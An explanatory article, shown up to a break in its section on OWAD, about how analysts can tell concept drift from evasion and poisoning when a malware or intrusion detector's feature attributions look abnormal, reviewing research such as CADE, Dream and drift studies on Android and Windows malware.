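# Telling concept drift from deliberate manipulation when a security model's explanations look abnormal

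## What an anomalous explanation is and what can cause it

Antivirus products and network monitors often use machine learning to score new software or traffic based on past examples. Many of these detectors can also report which features of a file or connection drove each decision, and analysts use these explanations to check a verdict before acting on it. Most explanations look much like earlier ones. When one does not, the analyst has to guess at the cause. A company may have released a new kind of legitimate program, a malware family may be new or rewritten by its developers, or somebody may have altered a file or the detector's training data to make the detector err. These cases need different repairs, and the repair for one can do damage in another, so it matters how far the explanation helps analysts tell them apart.

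### From a file to a score

A detector works on a row of numbers, and somebody must first decide what those numbers record. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) describes how this is done for Drebin, a widely used Android malware detector. Drebin unpacks an app without running it and collects eight kinds of text strings, including the permissions the app requests, the hardware it needs, the system functions its code calls and the network addresses it contains. Every distinct string in the training apps becomes one feature. A new app gets a 1 for each of these strings it contains and a 0 for every other, which makes a row of more than a million entries, nearly all zero.

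The raw lists can be longer still. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found 9.69 million distinct strings in *LAMDA*, a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and kept 4,561 after dropping those that barely varied from app to app. For Windows programs, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) lists header fields, section properties and imported functions as typical features. Intrusion detectors usually group network packets that share a source and a destination into a "flow" and use features that describe the flow. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used 83 features per flow, including the destination port, the protocol and 77 statistical measurements.

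The simplest way to get from features to a score is a weighted sum. Training gives each feature a weight, and Drebin adds up the weights of the features present, plus a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A score of zero or more means malware. Many intrusion detectors have no attack examples to learn from, so engineers train them on normal data alone, as Han, Wang and colleagues explain in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023). For instance, they can use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training, it rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the size of the error can serve as the score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

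An attribution is a number for each input feature that gives how much the feature pushed the score up or down. In malware detection a positive number usually marks a push towards "malicious" and a negative one a push towards "benign". One common recipe, gradient-times-input, multiplies the value of each feature by the slope of the score with respect to that feature:

attributionᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

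Multiplying the slope by xᵢ gives features the app does not have an attribution of zero. The slope alone can give these features large values, and Melis and colleagues point out that this makes predictions hard to interpret when most features are absent. In a weighted sum, the slope is the weight, so a feature that is present gets its weight as its attribution. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual one. For a weighted sum with an all-zero baseline, it gives exactly the same numbers. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is based on cooperative game theory. Roughly, it averages the change in the score when a feature joins many different combinations of the others. On more complicated models, the methods can give different attributions, so an explanation may look odd under one of them and ordinary under another.

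An anomalous explanation is an attribution pattern, for one input or a batch, that differs from those the detector produced on its reference data. How different it appears depends on the measure used. Haque and colleagues compared the top 100 features by SHAP value in consecutive months of their collection, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two lists are the same and 1 when they share nothing. The distance stayed close to 0.9 for most of the period, so consecutive months shared only about 18 of their top 100 features. Some of this change is probably noise, because they used 100 test apps a month and, according to a caution relayed by Alharbi and Syed, random sampling in this version of SHAP can make attributions unstable. Even so, an analyst who raised an alarm at every large change in the top features would raise one nearly every month. Haque and colleagues name retraining, shifts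 in the data and adversarial influence as possible causes of such changes, but do not try to say which was responsible.

### One pattern with three histories

Suppose a linear detector with no constant term scores an app that has three features with nonzero weights: it sends SMS messages (+2), reads the phone's contacts (+1) and contains a popular advertising library (−4). The library has a large negative weight because it appeared almost only in legitimate apps in the training data. The total is −1, so the detector labels the app benign. Apps that send messages and read contacts have rarely contained this library before, so the explanation counts as anomalous. It could have at least three different causes.

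A start-up may have launched a messaging app that sends texts, reads contacts to find the user's friends, and is funded by adverts. In that case the benign verdict is right, and the only problem is that the detector's reference data no longer cover current legitimate software.

Or criminals may have written a new malware family that copies contacts and sends messages to premium-rate numbers, and included the advertising library to earn a little extra money. In that case the verdict is wrong, but nobody was trying to fool the detector.

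Or the file may be malware that the detector used to catch. It scored +3 until its author added the library, which it never uses, and now it scores −1. Melis and colleagues explain that attackers would rather add features than remove them because removing one can easily break the malicious function, while adding a permission or code that never runs leaves it intact.

The attributions are +2, +1 and −4 in all three cases. A better explanation method would not tell the cases apart, because any such method works from the model and the feature row, which are also the same, but better features might. Melis and colleagues note that a defender can discard features from code that never executes, which would remove the unused library's features from the padded malware and return its score to +3. The attacker could then make the program call the library, though this takes more work and risks breaking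 the program.

### Concept drift

The messaging app and the new family are both examples of concept drift: a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the correct label, that makes a trained model less reliable. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines it as a change in the joint probability P(x, y), where x is the feature row and y the correct label. Han and colleagues split that probability in two:

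P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) is how often a given feature row occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is for an app with that row. Suppose an app store receives 10,000 apps a month, and normally two of them have the pattern above, both legitimate. Next month 200 have it. If all 200 are legitimate messaging apps, P(x) has risen from 0.0002 to 0.02, while the chance that such an app is malware is still zero. If 190 of them belong to the new malware family, P(x) has risen by the same amount, but the chance of malware has risen from zero to 95%. Both figures would be the same if those 190 were padded copies of old malware instead. The formula can therefore distinguish legitimate change from malicious change if someone has correct labels for a good part of the 200, but it cannot distinguish a new family from a disguised old one.

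Those labels tend to come late. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), this is why the most common drift monitors, which track a model's error rate, are of limited use for malware. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) adds that the different shifts are hard to separate using a finite set of samples, and *Transcending Transcend* (2020) follows security researchers' custom of calling them all concept drift.

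A change in P(x) alone can reduce a real detector's performance, because the detector has learned the right answer only where it had data, and elsewhere its answer is more or less a guess. Han and colleagues write that such a change does not reduce performance, which is true of a model that has learned the right answer for every possible input. The messaging app passes because it happens to carry adverts. Without them it would have scored +3 and the detector would have blocked it.

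Drift can severely degrade a detector's performance. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. On unseen apps from those two years, the best detector scored 97.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines how much malware a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. On apps from 2018 to 2025, the same detector's F1 score averaged 47.2, varying widely between years, and it missed 64% of the malware. Its false alarm rate on legitimate apps stayed below 3% throughout. This suggests that on Android mainly the malware changes. Consistent with this, Alam and colleagues found that their models were consistently less confident about malware than about benign apps. Detectors that learn from normal data alone are instead vulnerable to drift in legitimate behaviour, known as normality shift.

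Drift in malware can mean a new class or a change within a known one. Yang and colleagues make this distinction and focus on new classes, such as a family absent from the training data. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* instead describes changes to existing families, including new functions, obfuscation and adaptation to other environments, as the main source of drift. The dataset of Haque and colleagues contains many examples of both. It has 1,380 families and about 150,000 more samples without a family label, and only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. Among those ten, Airpush and Plankton kept fairly stable features, while Umpay and Fakeapp changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. A new family counts as a new class if the detector sorts malware into families, but as a change within the class "malware" if the detector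 only separates malicious from benign software.

### Evasion and poisoning

Manipulation is a change to inputs or training data meant to mislead the detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, divides such attacks by the stage at which they occur. Evasion happens after training, when someone alters a malicious input so that the finished detector passes it, as with the padded malware. The changes can be simple. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, people got past a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping, masking or blurring images.

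Poisoning happens during training, when someone adds crafted samples to the training data so that the next version of the detector makes mistakes. For instance, an attacker could publish a large number of harmless apps that send messages, read contacts and carry the advertising library. The apps would be correctly labelled as harmless, but retraining on them might push the library's weight from −4 to −6. Malware carrying the library could then have two more points' worth of suspicious features without being detected. Vassilev and colleagues consider such correctly labelled attacks realistic for malware detection because attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, while antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels.

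Retraining a detector to keep up with drift can also expose it to manipulation. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their detectors on recent data because the plant's signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can cause the detector to miss a real attack later.

Drift and manipulation overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Transcending Transcend* attributes drift in malware to the profit motive, which leads malware authors to keep changing their programs to get past app stores, antivirus companies and users. Alam and colleagues count obfuscation and packing, which conceal a program's code from scanners, as causes of drift. At least some of the same files would count as evasion under the NIST terminology. The difference is the purpose of the change, which a feature row does not record. Packing a program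 to get past scanners in general, rather than a particular model, falls somewhere between drift and manipulation.

### What exactly looks abnormal

One odd file is a different finding from a shift across a month's files. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors, describes a proposal to count a change as drift only if the new pattern lasts for at least two points in time, to exclude momentary outliers. By that rule, a single file cannot establish drift. A batch can also shift even when no file in it looks strange. If the share of apps with the advertising library rises from 5% to 30%, the library's average attribution moves from −0.2 to −1.2, though each app may still look like thousands before it.

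Alharbi and Syed include both kinds of check in their proposed system for ranking suspicious Windows files. One flags individual files on which the model may be unreliable. The other compares each week's batch, 45,000 files in their main dataset, with an earlier reference period and flags the week as a whole. Their paper sets the test procedure in advance and has no results yet, but the weekly check could not replace the per-file check, because a single manipulated file in a batch that large would have no noticeable effect on the week's statistics.

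The meaning of an explanation also depends on which system's decision it explains. Many defences add a drift detector, a second system that monitors the classifier's inputs, outputs or explanations for drift, and its decisions can be explained too. An attribution of the classifier's decision accounts for the score of −1, and the advertising library ranks highest. An explanation of the drift detector's decision accounts for the app's distance from the training data, and the highest-ranked features may be quite different. Suppose the developers also used a rare programming framework to which the classifier gives a weight of zero. The framework's attribution in the classifier's decision is zero, but it may be the main reason the app is far from the training data. Yang and colleagues explain distance for this reason, and *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android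 Malware Classification* (2024) ties its drift detector to concepts of malware behaviour that an expert can correct.

A drift detector may also ignore attributions. In Alharbi and Syed's design, the check on individual files uses only the classifier's score. If a score of −1 is common among benign apps, a file like the one in the example would pass that check no matter how odd its attributions were.

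### What each cause calls for

A mistaken reading does the most harm when a detector updates itself. Alam and colleagues describe systems that retrain on their own confident predictions because they lack timely labels. One of them, the Android detector DroidEvolver, performed poorly when researchers tested it with realistic proportions of malware. Its wrong predictions became training labels, which led to more wrong predictions, and its performance suddenly collapsed without any attacker being involved.

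A suspicious file kept out of training can usefully be added once an analyst has settled its label. Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples with their correct labels, among the more promising defences against evasion, though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

| Cause | Response | Harm from the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed legitimate software | Update the benign data and retrain | Quarantine blocks harmless programs and leaves the detector out of date |
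| New or changed malware family | Label samples, add or refresh the family, retrain | Adding the samples to the benign data teaches the next version to pass the whole family |
| Evasion | Quarantine the file and keep it out of training until an analyst confirms the label | Filing it as benign reinforces the trick; filing it as a new family can turn a common library into a sign of malware |
| Poisoning | Quarantine the suspect samples and keep them out of training | Retraining to follow the supposed drift builds the attacker's samples into the next version |

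Since the correct label usually arrives after the decision, defenders need a default way to interpret or handle anomalies, and there are four main options. They can assume that anomalies are mostly new or changed malware and look for the features that make a sample new, as CADE does. They can assume that anomalies are mostly changes in normal behaviour and focus on keeping the detector's record of normal behaviour up to date, as Han and colleagues do. They can have the model withhold its decision and pass the file on without naming a cause, an approach best known from *Transcending Transcend*. Or they can presume an attack until someone has cleared the file, though how serious the drawbacks are depends heavily on how rare attacks are among all anomalies.

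## The view that anomalies mostly show new or changed malware

Many researchers treat an unusual sample as probable new malware, which analysts should explain, label and add to the training data. Their main argument is that malware authors lose income when a detector recognises their programs, while developers of legitimate apps gain nothing by looking unfamiliar to it. *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2025) cites an estimate of about 320,000 new malware samples a day. A detector's performance can also decline quickly. Alharbi and Syed cite an Android detector, trained on a year of data, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

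If most of these errors come from malware the detector has not seen, analysts benefit most from learning what makes a sample new. With only an alarm, an analyst has thousands of features to go through. A short list of the features that separate the file from known malware could quickly show, for example, that a new family sends premium-rate texts. Labeling a few such files can then help the detector catch the rest of the family.

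### Which apps cause the errors

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested the premise on Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear detector with Drebin's features on the first six months of apps. For each later month, they also trained an "oracle" detector on the same data plus half of that month's apps, then compared the two detectors on the other half. No defender could deploy an oracle, because it learns from apps that have yet to arrive. But when it does much better than the original detector, the month must contain something new that the detector could have learned.

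They also trained oracles that received the month's malware but not its legitimate apps. Leaving those apps out made very little difference, which suggests that changes in legitimate software did not cause many errors. This fits the low false alarm rate that Haque and colleagues found on later legitimate apps.

To find out which malware was responsible, Chow and colleagues picked the three months in which the oracle's lead grew fastest and counted the files that only the oracle caught. The Airpush family accounted for the improvement in one month, and Airpush and Dnotua accounted for it in the other two. They conclude that these two families explain most of the drop in performance. Dnotua was new, with no samples in the first six months, and adding some of its later samples to the training data raised the detector's performance considerably. Airpush was present from the start but changed.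 A detector trained only on early Airpush and legitimate apps caught 51% of later Airpush samples, whereas one trained the same way on the Revmob family caught 100% of later Revmob samples.

A low detection rate on later samples may reflect limited training data rather than a change in the malware. A detector trained on early samples of the Kuguo family caught only 37% of later ones, which Chow and colleagues take as a sign that Kuguo evolved. Yet a detector trained on early samples of a different family, Dowgin, caught 94% of the later Kuguo samples. The old data therefore already contained most of what a detector needed to recognise later Kuguo, so the early Kuguo samples may have been too few or too uniform.

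The features behind the improvement are also ordinary. On the Dnotua samples that the original detector missed, the oracle relied heavily on the web address of Google Tag Manager, a tracking and advertising tool, and on a call that starts a background service. The weight of the address rose about sixtyfold. The address appears in 89% of Dnotua samples, but also in 39% of the legitimate apps. An analyst who saw it at the top of an odd explanation would learn how the detector recognises Dnotua, but would have little reason to suspect malware rather than a new kind of legitimate app.

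The study covers only one dataset and one linear model, and it keeps only the five largest of 177 malware families, so it would miss drift made up of many small families. It also needs correct labels for every month, which analysts have only afterwards. Chow and colleagues add that the cause may be real changes in malware, a feature set that describes programs imprecisely, or both.

Their result also doesn't show that anomalies are mostly malware, because an anomaly need not be an error. Suppose 300 legitimate and 100 malicious apps in a month have strange explanations, and the detector misjudges 5 of the legitimate ones and 80 of the malicious ones. Malware accounts for 94% of the errors but only a quarter of the anomalies. The oracle experiment supports a claim about errors in detectors that learn from both malware and legitimate apps.

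### How CADE finds samples that fit no known class

Much of the later work on explaining new malware builds on CADE, a drift detector that Yang and colleagues published in 2021. CADE runs alongside the classifier, looks for odd inputs, and then explains them, whereas an analyst who worries about an odd attribution starts from the explanation.

It uses a distance, rather than the classifier's own confidence, to measure how well a file fits a family compared with the family's other members. A classifier trained only on families A and B divides 100% confidence between them. If a file from an unknown family C fits both very badly, but A a little less badly, the classifier can still report 95% for A.

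Distances between raw feature rows work poorly when there are more than a thousand features, so CADE first trains an autoencoder to compress each row. In the Android tests it turned 1,340 features into 7 numbers, which give the file a position in what researchers call the latent space. An ordinary autoencoder only has to rebuild its input. CADE's version also uses the family labels, by comparing pairs of training samples. Its training minimises

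average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average over pairs of [(1 − y)d² + y × max(0, m − d)²]

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and d is the distance between the two members of a pair in the latent space. The label y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they do not, and λ sets the weight of the pair term in the loss. With a margin m of 10, two samples of the same family at distance 3 add 9 to the pair term, so training pulls them together. Two samples of different families at distance 3 add 49, so training pushes them apart until they are at least 10 apart. The result should be one tight cluster per family with empty space between clusters.

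CADE then takes the average position of each class as its centroid. Some classes are more spread out than others, so a single distance limit would not suit them all. For each class i, CADE finds the median distance of the training samples from their centroid, and then the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which measures how much those distances typically vary:

MADᵢ = b × median of |d − median distanceᵢ|

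where b is a fixed scaling constant. The score of a new file with respect to class i is

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − median distanceᵢ| / MADᵢ

CADE calls the file a drifting sample if this score exceeds 3.5 for every class, a threshold taken from experience. Suppose the samples of one family typically lie 1.0 from their centroid with a MAD of 0.2, and those of a looser family lie 2.0 away with a MAD of 0.8. A file at distance 2 from the tight family's centroid and 4 from the loose family's scores 5 for the tight family and 2.5 for the loose one. CADE treats it as an ordinary sample because the second score is below 3.5. It would still name the tight family as the file's closest class, since it picks that by plain distance.

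CADE also ranks drifting samples by plain distance from their nearest centroid, furthest first, so that analysts with little time see the most novel files first. A file just outside a widely spread family can therefore rank above one that is much more unusual for its own family.

### Why it explains the distance

Yang and colleagues tried to explain flagged files by looking for the smallest set of changes that would turn each one back into an ordinary file, but this mostly failed. Methods for explaining classifiers often do something like this, changing features until the input crosses the decision boundary. Drifting samples, however, are few and can lie almost anywhere in a very large space, often far from any boundary. If no small change gets the file across, the method receives no signal about which changes helped.

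Distance to a class centroid gives a signal at every step, even if the file never crosses the decision boundary. CADE finds the class with the nearest centroid and uses the training sample closest to that centroid as a reference. It then looks for features of the drifting file that move it towards the centroid when replaced with the reference sample's values. Using values from a real sample matters because many features are yes-or-no or categorical, and adding 0.3 to a permission would make no sense.

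A mask m records the choice, with mᵢ = 1 if feature i takes the reference value and 0 if it keeps its own. CADE ignores features on which the two files already agree. For the rest, it gives each feature a probability pᵢ of being in the mask and adjusts the probabilities to minimise

average of ‖f(x′) − c‖ + λ₁ × (‖m‖₁ + ‖m‖₂)

where x′ is the file after the swaps, f(x′) its position in the latent space and c the centroid. The second part is a penalty that grows with the number of swapped features and keeps the list short. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no slope to follow, CADE replaces it during the search with a smooth approximation that can take values in between.

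The output lists features without marking them as malicious or benign. The list also depends on the comparison class. If a banking trojan is closest to a spyware family, the output lists the features that distinguish it from that spyware, which may not be the ones that make it harmful.

### Results on families left out of training

Yang and colleagues tested CADE by leaving one class at a time out of the training data. For malware, they used 3,317 samples from eight families in the Drebin collection. They trained on the older 80% of samples from seven families, then checked whether CADE could pick out the eighth family when it was mixed with the newer 20%. For network traffic, they used IDS2018, a public collection of normal traffic and known attacks, and left out each of three attack types in turn.

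CADE reached an average F1 of 0.96 on both Drebin and IDS2018. Transcend, an earlier system that withholds decisions on samples that fit their class badly, reached 0.80 on Drebin and 0.65 on IDS2018. Its IDS2018 results ranged from failure to an almost perfect score when a flooding attack called DoS-Hulk was the hidden class. An ordinary autoencoder with the same threshold rule scored 0.72 on Drebin and 0.74 on IDS2018, so most of CADE's advantage over it seems to come from using the labels.

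These scores are somewhat optimistic. Yang and colleagues simulated an analyst who works down the ranked list, then reported the best F1 at any stopping point, but a real analyst would not know where to stop. When Guldemir and colleagues ran CADE on the same eight families, its average F1 was only 0.62. They do not explain the gap, though part of it may come from using CADE's fixed threshold rather than choosing the best stopping point afterward. Based on the file counts in their tests, flagging every file as new would have given an average of about 0.53. Their own system, which allows a family to have several clusters, averaged 0.81. On Windows malware, its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 depending on which family was hidden.

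A more basic problem with using the Drebin test to support the malware view is that every file in it was malware, so any anomaly had to be malware too. Chow and colleagues make a similar complaint about CADE's artificially balanced, malware-only data. IDS2018 included normal traffic, but the hidden class was always an attack. High scores show that CADE can notice an unfamiliar class, but not how often an unfamiliar class is malicious in practice.

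A test with the security company Blue Hexagon was more realistic, but again used only malware. Yang and colleagues trained CADE on 10 Windows families and tested it on a month of samples that included 160 unseen families. CADE detected samples from 153 of them, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because some new variants of known families differed more from older samples of those families than the unseen families did. These variants counted as false alarms in the test, but an analyst might well want to see them.

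Variants matter more in a detector that only separates malware from legitimate apps, and Yang and colleagues did include both here. They trained such a detector on Drebin and applied it to Marvin, a slightly newer collection, where its F1 was just 0.70. CADE then chose 150 drifting samples from a separate part of Marvin, which they added to the training data with correct labels. After retraining, F1 rose to 0.92. When Transcend chose the samples, F1 never exceeded 0.76, even with 250 of them. This is probably the best evidence that learning from anomalies is worthwhile, because a small, well-chosen set of labels recovered most of the lost performance. Since the chosen samples could be malicious or legitimate, the result supports labelling anomalies of either kind.

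Yang and colleagues tested CADE's explanations on one hidden class per dataset by swapping the selected features and measuring how far the samples moved. On Drebin, the distance to the nearest centroid fell by 98.8%, and 97.64% of the samples crossed the boundary and no longer counted as drifting. On IDS2018, the distance fell by 79.9%, but only 1.41% of the samples crossed. Other explanation methods did worse on both measures, with hardly any samples crossing. Still, CADE's explanation of an unfamiliar network flow gives an analyst about 16 of 83 features, which in nearly all cases are not enough to account for the alarm.

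### FakeDoc and Tinba

Two cases suggest how useful such a list is to an analyst. Yang and colleagues hid the Android family FakeDoc from training and picked one of its samples at random. The nearest known family was GingerMaster, and CADE selected 42 features, 27 of which the sample contained. According to outside reports, FakeDoc signs its victims up for paid services by text message, and GingerMaster usually does not. Many of the features concerned text messages: permissions to send, read, receive and write them, and the system call that sends them. Others fit the same purpose less directly, such as the permissions to disable the lock screen and to end background processes, which could include one that displays incoming messages.

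This is a good result, since the list points to what the malware does. But Yang and colleagues already knew the file was FakeDoc and checked the features against reports about it. A legitimate messaging app also sends and reads texts and looks at contacts, so its list could look much the same if GingerMaster were the nearest known family. FakeDoc's list also includes the address of an advertising service it often uses, much like the library in the earlier example of the app with three possible histories. An analyst would still have to find out whether the app sends paid messages without asking.

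The Windows case is harder to interpret. Blue Hexagon's analysts asked to include Tinba, a trojan that targets banking websites, in the test because it had been unusually good at evading machine-learning detectors. Its nearest known family was Wabot, and CADE selected 45 features. One was a setting that marks a program as able to handle memory addresses above two gigabytes. Compilers for 64-bit programs switch it on by default, and most Windows malware is 32-bit, so Yang and colleagues suggest that it partly explains Tinba's success. Two other features were an imported encryption library and UPX, a common packing tool.

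All of this fits malware drift, since developers move to newer compilers and use standard tools, which makes the new version look different from the old. It fits evasion equally well, since packing is a familiar way to get past scanners, and this family was in the test precisely because it got past them. The features would be the same whether Tinba's developers had never thought about machine learning or had tested every build against a commercial detector. Guldemir and colleagues avoided this difficulty by removing packed files from their Windows data, arguing that packing makes accurate drift detection difficult. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also removes many of the files for which one would most like to know the cause.

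### Tying the explanation to the classifier and to behaviour

CADE's distances don't take the classifier into account, so a file can be far from the training data and still be classified correctly, or close to it and misclassified. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this matters. It tests how well several drift detectors pick out the files that an Android malware detector would misjudge in each year from 2016 to 2020. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a misjudged file gets a higher drift score than a correctly judged one, so guessing gives 0.5. CADE averaged 0.645, about the same as the classifier's plain confidence (0.647), and by 2020 it had fallen to 0.487. CADE was designed mainly to find new families rather than misjudged files, but this result is much less encouraging than the one on Marvin.

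Dream, the system that He and colleagues built, keeps the contrastive autoencoder and adds two things. The first is a link to the classifier. Dream rebuilds each file from its compressed version and asks the classifier to judge both. For a familiar file the two answers should agree. If the classifier gives 95% for one family on the original and 30% on the rebuilt file, Dream's compressed description has missed something the classifier relies on. The drift score combines this disagreement with the classifier's own uncertainty:

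drift(x) = −log M(x)[ŷ] − λ₃ × Σᵢ M(x)ᵢ log M(x̂)ᵢ

M(x)ᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to family i, ŷ is the family it predicts, and x̂ is the rebuilt file. Dream averaged 0.791 on the test of misjudged files. In tests with hidden families, CADE did about as well as Dream when the classifier used Drebin's simple features, but CADE's performance dropped by up to 26.5% with more complex ones.

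The other addition is a set of ten named behaviours, such as stealing private data, controlling a device remotely and demanding a ransom. He and colleagues reserved part of the latent space for these behaviours and trained each position to indicate whether one of them is present. Dream can then explain a drifting file by the behaviours that set it apart, which an analyst can check more easily than a list of system calls. If Dream misses that a file allows remote control, the analyst can mark the behaviour, and retraining updates the classifier and the drift detector together.

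Dream's method helped most when analysts could label very few files. In tests using Drebin's features and dataset, with one family hidden at a time, ordinary retraining with 20 labelled files gave an average F1 of 0.53, while Dream's method gave 0.93. With 100 labels, the scores were 0.92 and 0.98. Dream also did better with wrong labels, with an F1 of 0.97 against 0.80 for ordinary retraining when 6% of 50 labels were wrong. However, the behaviour labels came from published threat reports on each family, so the simulated analyst had information that often would not exist yet for a new family.

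Dream's explanations also did better than CADE's on a test of whether swapping the selected features makes a file look ordinary again. Both systems reduced the distance to the reference sample by 97%. After the swap, 33% of training samples had a drift score at least as high as the altered file's with Dream's features, compared with 17% with CADE's. The comparison favours Dream because it uses Dream's own drift score, but the result agrees with CADE's IDS2018 result that a large reduction in distance can leave the decision unexplained.

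Recent work has moved towards Windows malware and rule-based explanations. *Explaining Concept Drift in Windows PE Malware with Integrated Gradients and Behavioral Analysis*, a 2026 article by Guldemir and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients to the drift score of the team's own detector to measure how much each feature contributes to making a file look new. According to Alharbi and Syed, the team also compares the capabilities of drifting and non-drifting files, using a capability-recognition tool and a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The behaviour of the two groups differed clearly in some malware families and less so in others. A file can therefore look new to a detector while doing little that is new, as one would expect if its developers had only repackaged it.

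*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* follows six Windows malware families by training decision trees on successive periods and comparing their rules. An analyst can read directly which conditions have appeared or vanished. Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, make a similar comparison between original samples and variants that they evolved artificially, so they know exactly which features changed. However, they are using deliberate alteration as a substitute for natural evolution, and the rules would describe both in the same way.

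Explanations have been slower to reach everyday retraining. In *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin (2025) complain that existing drift detectors and retraining pipelines are not explainable at all. CADE and Dream are exceptions, but the complaint suggests that few others had used explanations in this way.

### What the analyst still has to decide

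The main objection to reading anomalies as malware evolution is that the explanations do not show that the malware evolved. Yang and colleagues say that drift may come from attackers changing their malware, organic changes in behaviour or unknown bugs in the system, and they present the explanation as a way to reason about the cause. But CADE returns only the features that make a file unusual, so the analyst has to infer the cause.

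They also put adversarial attacks on CADE out of scope, leaving for future work an attack in which somebody alters a drifting sample until it looks like an ordinary one. If that succeeds, CADE raises no alarm and has nothing to explain, so it would miss the most careful attackers. He and colleagues likewise exclude intentional attacks. No paper examined attacks on malware drift detectors directly until *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026).

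A supporter of the malware view can reply that the cause of an anomaly often doesn't affect the repair. Tinba is malware whether its developers packed it out of habit or to fool a detector, and once an analyst has confirmed this, adding it to the training data with the right label helps in both cases. Similarly, if an unusual app is legitimate, the analyst labels it harmless and the detector learns from it. On this argument, presuming malware does little harm as long as a person checks every file before it enters the training data, and the presumption only determines which files to check first.

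That reply is good for evasion, but it does not work for poisoning. In the earlier example, an attacker publishes harmless apps to build up trust in an advertising library. CADE may well flag those apps and rank them near the top, since they resemble nothing in the training data. An analyst correctly labels them harmless, and retraining then teaches the model to trust the library, as the attacker wanted. In the Marvin experiment, 150 well-chosen samples raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.92, so an attacker who can get samples chosen may be able to do a lot of harm with very few. Dream's resistance to wrong labels would not help here, because the labels are right.

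## The view that anomalies mostly show changed normal behaviour

People who monitor networks and system logs, rather than apps, often start from the opposite assumption, that unusual activity probably means legitimate behaviour has changed. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) lists typical reasons, such as a rearranged network, new or retired services, software updates, and staff who work differently after a change in company policy. Large organisations go through all of these regularly.

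Attacks usually make up a tiny share of activity, so even a small legitimate change can produce far more anomalies than an attack. Suppose a server writes 100,000 log entries a week, an intruder causes 20 of them, and a software update changes the pattern of 1% of the rest. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar would raise about 1,020 alarms, 98% of them from the update.

The kind of drift that affects a detector also depends on its training data. Han and colleagues point out that a detector trained only on normal data is immune to drift in attacks, because it never learned what the old attacks looked like. It is exposed mainly to normality shift. *CAShift* (2025), a benchmark built from cloud system logs, found that this shift significantly affects existing log-based detectors. Chow and colleagues' contrary finding, that changes in legitimate apps caused few errors, came from a detector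 also trained on malware.

The same difference may explain an odd result in network traffic. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, write that even subtle changes in benign traffic often cause false alarms to rise sharply. They trained a detector on both benign and attack traffic from a large company, then ran it unchanged on later traffic. Benign traffic had shifted significantly, yet the false alarm rate fell from 3.3% to 1.6%, while the share of attacks it missed rose from 5% to 11%. The case for attributing anomalies to changed normal behaviour is therefore much stronger when the detector was trained only on benign data.

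### Why the detector cannot tell on its own

A classifier that knows several malware families can at least report that a file fits none of them. A normal-only detector has one class, and it treats everything outside that class as an attack. To judge how likely an unusual event x is to be an attack, one would need

P(attack | x) = P(x | attack) P(attack) / [P(x | attack) P(attack) + P(x | normal) P(normal)]

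The detector has learned only to approximate P(x | normal) for past activity. If x was rare in the old data, whether it now suggests drift or manipulation depends on how common it is in current normal activity and how often attacks produce it, and the detector has no data on either. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a normal network connection that a detector flags because it differs from the learned pattern.

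Han and colleagues analysed 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. One user could log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth, which they treat as a change in normal behaviour. However, an intruder using a stolen account might also suddenly spread to hundreds of machines, and this detector was built to find that kind of attack.

### How OWAD handles a shift

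Han and colleagues built OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection) for this problem. It compares a batch of old samples known to be normal with a new batch of unknown samples. It then picks a few new samples for people to check and updates the detector with those that turn out to be normal.

The first step is to put the detector's scores on a more useful scale. Suppose a higher score means "more normal". Raw scores often bunch together between 0.9 and 1, and a score of 0.92 doesn't mean that the event has a 92% chance of being normal. OWAD replaces each score with a false positive rate:

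C(f(x)) = share of old normal samples that would raise an alarm if f(x) were the threshold

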